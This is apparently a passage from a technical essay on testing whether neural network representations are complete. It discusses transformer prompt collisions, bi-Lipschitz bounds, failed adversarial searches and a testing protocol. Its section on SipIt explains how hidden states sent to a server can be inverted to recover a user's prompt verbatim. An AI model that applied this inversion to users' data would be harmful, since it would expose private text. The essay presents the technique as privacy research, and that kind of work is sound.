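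Long prompts can bring states much closer together. Suppose attention takes a plain average, the start token has the value 1, and the token a has the value 0. After n copies of a, the state is 1/(n+1). Each n gives a different state, so the map from prompts to states is injective on these prompts, but the states for 1,000 and 1,001 copies differ by slightly less than 0.000001.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that something similar happens in real transformers: certain pairs of different sequences have last-position states that are arbitrarily close. Low-precision number formats make the effect worse, and it leads to errors in counting and copying. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a related bound. If two prompts share a long beginning and then differ in endings of equal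 length with the same last token, the distance between their outputs is at most

C · (length of the ending) / (length of the shared beginning)

where C depends on the model. If C is large, the bound may have little effect at practical lengths.

None of this contradicts the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that states differ but not by how much. On ordinary text, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between states in GPT-2 and Gemma rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off. Von Strauss, also using ordinary text, estimated a version of the lower constant c from the bi-Lipschitz condition by dividing the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. This ratio shrank for longer prompts. The two results are compatible because longer texts usually differ in more places, so the ratio can fall even if the distance between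 the states stays the same.

An adversarial search would look for the pairs of prompts with the closest hidden states instead of sampling typical pairs. It could start from long repetitions, or from words that the context does little to distinguish. *TIDE* (2026) suggests that rare, interchangeable tokens, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", may have nearly indistinguishable states in similar sentences. The search could then change the rest of each prompt to bring the two states even closer. The 5 billion sampled pairs provide good evidence that ordinary prompts don't collide by accident, but little evidence about what such a search would find.

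### Recovering the prompt from every position

Nikolaou and colleagues also present SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the first state depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state to within a tolerance. It keeps that token, then does the same for the second position, and so on.

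Searching one token at a time makes the problem manageable. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 needs at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It adjusts a free vector at the current position to reduce the difference between the predicted and observed states, then tries the untested token whose embedding is nearest to that vector.

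The team tested three methods on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, using GPT-2 small. A tenth of the prompts were random sequences of tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100% | 28 seconds |
| SipIt with candidates in random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| HardPrompts | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

HardPrompts is an earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts that produce a desired effect. It was not designed to recover an exact text, and the team had to replace its original objective, which compares text with images. Its score shows that the adapted search does not find the prompt, even though one exists that matches the states exactly. So if the same method had searched for a second prompt with those states and found none, that would have been very weak evidence that none exists.

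Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, independently ran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts, again with GPT-2 small, and the code recovered all of them. Their own method, which finishes adjusting the free vector before it tries any real tokens, recovered 73 per cent of the same prompts, and 96 per cent with more steps and more candidates. The errors were mostly common words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, whose embeddings are close together. The improvement with a wider search indicates that most of the errors came from the search, not from collisions.

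SipIt's perfect score is limited evidence for injectivity, because SipIt uses the states at all positions, while the theorem is about the last one. Suppose a model's state is the running total of its tokens. The prompt (1,2,3) has the states 1, 3 and 6, and subtracting each state from the next recovers the tokens after the first, which is itself the first state. But (3,2,1) also ends at 6, so the last state alone cannot identify the prompt. An algorithm like SipIt would recover every prompt from this model even though different prompts can share a final state. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last state alone to future work.

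SipIt also stops at the first token that matches. In tests on 4-bit versions of Mistral and Llama, it recovered every prompt after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token, so it never checked whether any of the remaining tokens also matched.

The result matters for privacy whether or not two different prompts can produce the same last hidden state. Some systems run a model's early layers on a user's device and send the hidden states to a server, on the assumption that the states conceal the text. Anyone with those states and the model's weights may be able to recover the text word for word. Both teams conclude that hidden states need the same protection as prompts.

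### More prompts than states

A computer stores each state with a fixed number of bits, so some prompts must collide once they outnumber the possible states.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about 128,000 tokens | 50,257 tokens |
| Bits needed to specify one token | 16.97 | 15.62 |
| Maximum prompt length | 131,072 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Bits needed to specify a prompt of that length | about 2.2 million | about 15,992 |
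| Numbers in a state | 4,096 | 768 |
| Bits in a 16-bit state | 65,536 | 12,288 |
| Bits in a 32-bit state | 131,072 | 24,576 |

When stored as 16-bit numbers, Llama's hidden state can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. There are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens, about 3 per cent of the maximum length, so some of them must produce exactly the same stored vector. With 32-bit numbers, such collisions are certain from 7,725 tokens. No choice of weights can avoid them.

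If GPT-2 small's hidden states have 16 bits per number, there are more possible prompts of 787 tokens than possible states, so at that length and above, some prompts must share a state. With 32 bits per number, there are more possible states than prompts that fit in the model's context window, so counting alone doesn't guarantee a collision.

Collisions can be likely even when there are enough possible states for every prompt to have its own. Suppose each of GPT-2's full-length prompts were assigned a random hidden state made up of 32-bit numbers. There are about 2³¹⁹⁸³ pairs of such prompts, and each pair would have a 1 in 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ chance of sharing a state, so we would expect about 2⁷⁴⁰⁷ colliding pairs. Real states are not random, but the example shows that the number of possible states alone provides little reassurance.

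The same calculation explains why sampling would miss these collisions. If states were assigned at random, the chance that a random pair of prompts shares a hidden state in Llama at 16-bit precision would be about 1 in 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and five billion pairs is only about 2³². We should therefore expect a search of that size to find nothing, even though collisions certainly exist.

Two long prompts that collide in this way would get the same prediction for the next token but might not get the same continuation. When the model processes that token, it also attends to the states at earlier positions, which can still differ between the prompts. The caution about connections that carry information past the layer under test therefore applies to language models too.

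### Free vectors in place of tokens

The theorem depends on the prompts being sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. If a tester can replace token embeddings with arbitrary vectors, two positions in GPT-2 small provide 1,536 adjustable numbers, but the hidden state has only 768, so the dimension count for continuous inputs guarantees collisions.

A result about which outputs a network can reach leads to a stronger conclusion. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that common transformer layers are surjective, meaning that every possible output vector comes from some input vector. These layers add a correction to their input:

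g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is layer normalisation and f is any continuous function. Normalised vectors have limited length, so the correction is limited too. In one dimension, x plus a limited continuous correction goes from minus infinity to plus infinity and takes every value in between. Topology extends this to vectors.

The argument also applies to the last position of a prompt while the earlier tokens stay fixed, because earlier positions do not depend on the last one. If the final vector can be chosen freely, a collision therefore exists for any target prompt and any other beginning, since some final vector reproduces the target's state. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that the existence of an input does not mean that anyone can find it efficiently.

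These collisions do not carry over to text, because the required vector is almost never a real token's embedding. But they complicate a feature-matching attack on a language model, because gradient descent needs continuous inputs and can match the target's state with a vector that corresponds to no token. The tester has to convert the result to real tokens and recheck the match, just as with an image after rounding it to whole pixel levels.

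### Injectivity and meaning

"The meeting is at noon" and "The meeting is at 12 pm" mean the same thing. If we count inputs with the same meaning as equivalent, a complete representation must map both sentences to the same features. An injective representation maps them to different features, so it is not invariant to paraphrase and cannot be complete for meaning.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested pairs of prompts whose differences do not affect the answer. In one experiment, they placed 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was always "dog", but the last-layer states were at least 3.494 apart in Mistral and 6.227 apart in Llama. In another, they varied only the symbol between the questions and answers in translation and arithmetic examples, and the states again differed although the correct answer was the same.

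This may not be a defect, because a state can encode meaning and wording in separate directions, like the word and the speaker in the earlier example. The theorem doesn't establish whether a model does this. It also applies to an untrained network with random weights, so injectivity is not evidence that a model has learned to represent meaning.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when researchers fail to read a fact about the prompt from a hidden state, the state still contains that fact. This is correct for exact states, but the fact may be present only in differences too small to use. Suppose a state is a + 0.00000001·b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The exact state determines both, but rounding it to six decimal places removes b.

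To test completeness for meaning, a tester would need to measure whether paraphrases have nearly the same features, and to search for prompts with different meanings whose features are at least as close. People would have to judge which prompts are equivalent, as with photographs and speech.

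## What a found collision shows, and what a failed search leaves open

A run of a feature-collision attack can end in three ways, and they have very different implications for completeness.

| Result of the run | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The features match, and the input is not equivalent to the target | The representation is not complete, provided the match is exact |
| The features match, and the input is equivalent to the target | Limited support for completeness |
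| The features never match | Nothing, because the search failed |

The last row holds because the target itself always has zero loss, so a search that can go anywhere and still ends with a high loss has missed a solution that exists. Features that are hard to reproduce in such a search are therefore not a sign of a good representation. If the search must stay close to a starting image, as with a feature adversary, there may be no match in the allowed region, so a failure can be informative once the tester has shown that the search works.

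### Four objections to a collision

One collision is enough to refute completeness, but only if the features really match, the tester attacked the right layer, the equivalence rule is right, and the inputs matter.

Gradient descent rarely makes features exactly equal, so a critic can say that most reported collisions are only near-collisions. A tester can sometimes calculate that an exact collision lies nearby. Suppose there are no more features than input values, and the features still differ from the target's by a distance r. Let σ be the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, so that some change to the input can move the features in any given direction at a rate of at least σ. An exact match then lies within about r/σ of the input found, as long as the Jacobian changes little over that distance. In the hand-worked run with the maximum, r was about 0.001 after 31 steps and σ was 1, so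 an exact match was about 0.001 away. The input found was 1.53 from the nearest shift of the target, so such a small correction could not have made it equivalent to the target. If there are more features than input values, this calculation generally can't be used, and the tester should claim only a near-collision.

A critic can also object that the tester attacked the wrong layer. A collision in a classifier's final scores doesn't show that earlier layers have lost the information, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues' invertible classifier illustrates. The tester should therefore attack the layer that the application uses and name that layer in the claim.

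The equivalence rule may be stricter than the representation's purpose requires. If the optimised input is a slightly shifted copy of the target, it counts as a collision under a rule that allows only rotations, but the designer may have wanted the two to have the same features. The tester can check this by remeasuring the distance under the loosest rule that anyone would defend. If that rule allows small shifts, a shifted seven is no longer a collision, but static with the features of a seven is still one under any sensible rule for digits.

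Finally, the colliding input may be random noise that the network will never be given in use. To find out whether collisions matter in practice, the tester can limit the search to inputs near real examples.

### A tolerance needs a scale

The map φ(x) = 0.001·x is injective, but it sends two inputs that are 10 apart to features that are 0.01 apart. With a tolerance of 0.01, a tester would report a near-collision even though the map loses no information.

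Comparing the distance between features with the distance between orbits is more informative. *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and Mixon, 2023) defines the lower Lipschitz bound α as the smallest ratio of feature distance to orbit distance for any two non-equivalent inputs, and the upper bound β as the largest (or the limits that the ratios approach, if no pair attains them). These are the best possible values of c and C in the bi-Lipschitz condition from the section on molecules. The distortion is the ratio β/α.

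For the map that multiplies by 0.001, α and β are both 0.001, so the distortion is 1 and the map preserves all relative distances. A map that keeps a number a unchanged and multiplies a second number b by 0.001 also has an α of 0.001, but its β is 1, so its distortion is 1,000. It makes differences in b very hard to detect next to differences in a. A small α is therefore a warning only when β is much larger, or when the features contain errors that do not shrink with the features.

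A single exact collision makes α zero. All maps without collisions get the same result on a yes-or-no test of completeness, but α also measures how much an error in the features matters. If two inputs' features are within a distance e of each other, the inputs' orbits are at most e/α apart. With e = 0.01 and α = 0.5, this bound is 0.02, so mixing up the two inputs would rarely matter. With the same e and α = 0.001, the bound is 10.

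*Bi-Lipschitz Quotient embedding for Euclidean Group actions on Data* (2024) similarly notes that applications may need to know how close two orbits are as well as whether they are the same, such as when searching a collection for the item most similar to a query. Cahill and colleagues show that if the distortion is 5, the item whose features are nearest the query's is at most five times as far from the query as the true nearest item.

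An attack can show that α is small but not that it is large. Each non-equivalent pair the attack finds has a ratio of at least α, so the smallest ratio found is an upper limit on α. Further searching can only lower that limit.

### Complete maps with a lower bound of zero

On three positions, the triple correlation is complete for every real signal, with no exceptions. The bispectrum entry B(0,0) determines F(0), and B(1,1) determines F(1) up to a shift, even when either coefficient is zero. Its lower Lipschitz bound is nevertheless zero, as we can see by comparing the constant signal (1,1,1) with (1+t, 1−t, 1) for smaller and smaller t:

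| t | Distance between orbits | Distance between features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.0671 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.0141 | 0.000671 | 0.047 |
| 0.001 | 0.00141 | 0.00000671 | 0.0047 |

The cause is symmetry. Shifting (1,1,1) leaves it unchanged, so at that point an invariant map must change at the same rate in the direction v as in the shifted versions of v. For v = (1,−1,0), the shifted versions are (0,1,−1) and (−1,0,1), and the three vectors add up to zero. If the map is differentiable, the three rates must also add up to zero, and since they are equal, each one is zero.

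Cahill and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a finite group, an invariant map cannot have a positive α if it is differentiable at an input that some non-identity transformation leaves unchanged. The all-zero input is always such an input for the groups they consider, so α is zero for the bispectrum, the triple correlation and every other polynomial invariant.

They also mention an older example, where the input is an unordered set of numbers and the features are the coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are those numbers. This representation is complete up to reordering. But if the numbers are 1 to 20, changing one coefficient by about a computer's rounding error moves several of the roots substantially.

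Taking a maximum can avoid the problem because a maximum is not differentiable everywhere. Suppose x and −x are equivalent. The features x² and |x| are both complete, but x² puts the inputs 0 and 0.01 only 0.0001 apart, while |x|, which is the larger of x and −x, keeps them 0.01 apart. Max filtering extends this to other groups by taking the largest dot product between the input and any transformed copy of a template. According to Cahill and colleagues, every finite group has some finite set of templates for which the resulting map has a positive α, and a positive α implies completeness.

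Apart from a ReLU and some rescaling, this is the max pooling that Sanborn and Miolane tested with too few filters to avoid collisions. With enough well-chosen filters, the maximum could be complete and have a positive lower bound, which the triple correlation can never have. *G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits* (2023) proves that α is positive for every complete coorbit embedding, a larger family that includes max filtering.

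### Collisions limit every classifier built on the same features

Engineers often train one network to produce features and then build several classifiers on top of it. If two inputs from different classes have the same features, all of those classifiers must give them the same output, and retraining the classifiers can't fix this. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) uses this fact to calculate a limit on how well any such classifier can perform.

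They assume that an adversary can move each example by a distance of up to ε. Two examples u and v from different classes are in conflict if the adversary can move them to inputs with the same features. If a classifier gives those features a probability p of belonging to u's class, it can give v's class at most 1 − p. Therefore

q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1

where q is the lowest probability of the correct class that the adversary can force for an example. The two probabilities of error must add up to at least 1. If 1,000 examples contain 100 conflicting pairs that do not overlap, the average probability of error is at least 10 per cent for every classifier built on those features.

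A ReLU can create a conflict between two examples. Suppose the features of an input (a, b) are max(a, 0) and max(b, 0), and the examples are u = (1,4) and v = (9,−5). Moving u to (4,0) and v to (4,−5) gives both examples the features (4,0), and each move has length 5. Without the ReLUs, the adversary would have to move both examples to their midpoint, and each move would have length 6.02. The ReLUs therefore reduce the ε needed for a conflict from 6.02 to 5.

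An incomplete search still gives a valid limit, because finding more conflicts can only tighten it. Missing a collision matters much more when claiming that a representation is complete, since a single collision would disprove the claim.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested small networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. In a three-layer network, the first linear layer and the first ReLU layer both increased the lowest loss that any later classifier could achieve. Narrower networks did worse, and adversarially trained ones did better than ordinary ones. The method does not handle attention, so it cannot be applied directly to transformers.

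The search for collisions starts by moving two examples to their midpoint, where they trivially have the same features. It then shortens the moves by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, going from one polytope to the next. This method can get stuck in a local minimum, but it was far better at finding collisions than an adapted version of Auto-PGD, a gradient-based attack. With Auto-PGD alone, the same networks would have seemed more robust than they were.

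This approach also answers part of the objection about irrelevant inputs, because every collision it counts lies within ε of real examples from two different classes. It does not cover collisions with static, which may be far from any example.

### Why the features may never match

Local minima can stop a search even when the network is very simple. Suppose the input is a single number x, the feature is x³ − 3x, and only identical inputs are equivalent. The target x = 3 has a feature of 18, which no other number shares. With small steps, a search that starts below 1 ends at x = −1, where the gradient is zero and the feature is only 2. With starting points drawn from a standard normal distribution, 84 per cent of runs get stuck there, with a squared-error loss of 256. Trying more starting points would help, but longer runs would not.

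The network's gradients may also be misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences against adversarial examples and found that seven owed at least some of their apparent strength to gradients that an attacker could not use. Their improved attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

They identified three causes. Some operations have no useful derivative, so the attack can compute the network's output as usual but substitute the derivative of a similar, smoother operation. (Feather and colleagues did something similar when they changed the gradient of the ReLU at the matched layer.) Some networks behave randomly, so the attack should average the gradient over many random draws. This would be sensible for Augerino too. In very long computations, gradients can shrink to almost nothing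 or grow out of control, and a change of variables can avoid the part that causes this.

The same paper lists five warning signs of bad gradients, such as an attack without gradients outperforming one that uses them, or an attack failing even when it can change the image without limit. Later work showed that a network can have bad gradients without showing these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the five signs as a conclusive test.

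*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes automatic checks for six kinds of attack failure. One check detects gradients that are zero or impossible to compute. Another detects attacks that find a successful input but return a later, unsuccessful one. The team found this second error in versions of a standard attack in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial examples. A collision search can avoid this error by keeping the input with the lowest loss so far.

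A third check tests whether the search stopped too early. It raises an alarm if the last ten steps account for at least 1 per cent of the total range of the loss. Feature matching would need a stricter rule. In the run by hand with the maximum, the loss fell by 36 per cent at every step, but the check would have stopped raising an alarm after 21 steps, when the loss was about 0.00007 and still falling at that rate. A tester who needs a close match should look at the loss on a logarithmic scale.

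Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six checks does not rule out a stronger attack.

### When every run returns to the target

If the features match and every result is equivalent to the target, the optimiser evidently works, at least from the starting points used. But there may be collisions that it cannot reach from those points.

In the example with the feature x³ − 3x, suppose the target is 0. The inputs √3 and −√3 (about ±1.73) have the same feature value as the target, so both are collisions. A search that starts between −1 and 1 always returns to 0, while one that starts outside this range finds a collision. If starting points are drawn from a standard normal distribution, 32 per cent of runs find a collision. If the standard deviation is reduced to 0.1, practically every run returns to the target and the map looks injective.

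As with the molecular descriptors, a search with random targets can also miss collisions, because such targets almost never lie in the exceptional set of a generically complete representation. Even a thousand successful recoveries of random targets would give no evidence about exceptional inputs, such as (10,5,0,5) for the triple correlation on four positions.

### What 100 runs without a collision can show

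Suppose each run has a probability p of finding a collision, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs find none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence, we find the value of p for which this probability is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs without a collision, this gives an upper limit of 2.95 per cent on the true success rate. If the rate were higher, all 100 runs would fail less than 5 per cent of the time. For a large number of runs n, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

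| Independent runs without a collision | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

This limit applies to the 100 runs, apparently one per digit, in which Sanborn and Miolane found no collision in the triple-correlation network. If the runs were independent, their attack's average success rate over digits and starting points was probably below about 3 per cent. The limit is much weaker for any particular digit, because one failed run only shows that the success rate is below 95 per cent. The runs could also have missed collisions confined to a few digits. If the attack always succeeded on 2 per cent of digits and never on the rest, a random sample of 100 would include none of the vulnerable digits 13 per cent of the time.

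Repeating the attack from different starting points on the same digits does not replace testing more digits. Ten starts on each of ten digits make 100 runs, but we may learn little more from them about how many digits have collisions than from one run per digit. If each digit either always or never leads to a collision, the upper limit on the share of vulnerable digits is 26 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the attack that produced the runs. A broken attack that never changes its random starting image would almost certainly find no collisions in 100 runs. The formula would correctly put that attack's success rate below 3 per cent, but another attack on the same network might succeed every time.

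### Planting a collision

The best way to test a search is to give it a collision that is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this for adversarial examples in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep all but the last layer of a defended network and train a new final layer so that the modified network is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed distance. They then run the original attack on the modified network. If the attack finds nothing there, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

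Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences with stronger attacks, and the team broke the other two. The team also tries about as many random inputs as the attack uses, because a planted example that random guessing can find is too easy to be a useful test.

A tester can adapt this idea to feature collisions. One way is to choose an input b that is not equivalent to the target x₀ and change the feature map to

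φ′(x) = φ(x) + w(x) · (φ(x₀) − φ(b))

where w is 1 at b, falls smoothly to zero further away, and is zero at x₀. The modified map gives b exactly the target's features. If w covers a wide region, the collision should be fairly easy to find. The tester can then make the region smaller until the search starts to miss it, which gives a rough measure of how small a collision the search can detect. The modified map is not exactly invariant, but it is only a test of the optimiser.

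Some maps have natural collisions that can also be used to test the search. For example, the signals with the same triple correlation as the target (10,5,0,5) form a circle, and only four points on it are shifts of the target. A working search from random starts should therefore usually end at a collision. If it does not, the tester should not trust its results on other targets.

Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient, because the network's own collisions may be harder to find than the planted one.

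### A protocol for testing completeness

The following steps would make a result much easier to interpret, whether or not the attack finds a collision:

1. Before the search, write down the equivalence rule, the range of allowed inputs, the layer, the tolerance and the distribution of starting points. This prevents the tester from adjusting the definition of a collision to fit the results.

2. Run the search on planted collisions, and compare it with random guessing. If it fails, fix it before testing the original network.

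3. Use many targets and several starts for each, with more than one level of starting noise. Include targets from any known exceptional set, and inputs that some of the transformations leave unchanged, since near-collisions are likely around them.

4. Repeat the test with a second search method that has different weaknesses. The evolutionary search that Tausani and colleagues use needs no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it. It matches activations only roughly, but gradient descent could start from its results and improve the match. For small ReLU networks, the convex method of Bhagoji and colleagues is another option.

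5. When comparing two representations, attack corresponding layers with the same number of features. Neither Sanborn and colleagues nor Sanborn and Miolane met both conditions. If a dimension count already guarantees collisions in one of the representations, say so before reporting the attack.

6. Report how many runs ended in each of the three ways. For each run, give the final loss, the distance between the features and the distance from the result to the target's orbit. Give the smallest ratio of feature distance to orbit distance among the non-equivalent results, as an upper limit on α. Compare the feature distances with those between equivalent inputs and between unrelated ones. A few pictures of typical results are useful but cannot replace these figures.

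7. Prove completeness where possible, and use the search for the parts that the proof doesn't cover. For the exact bispectrum, Kakarala's theorem can make a search for exact collisions unnecessary. The tester still has to check any earlier layers that the proof leaves out, and to search for near-collisions unless there is also a proof that α is positive.
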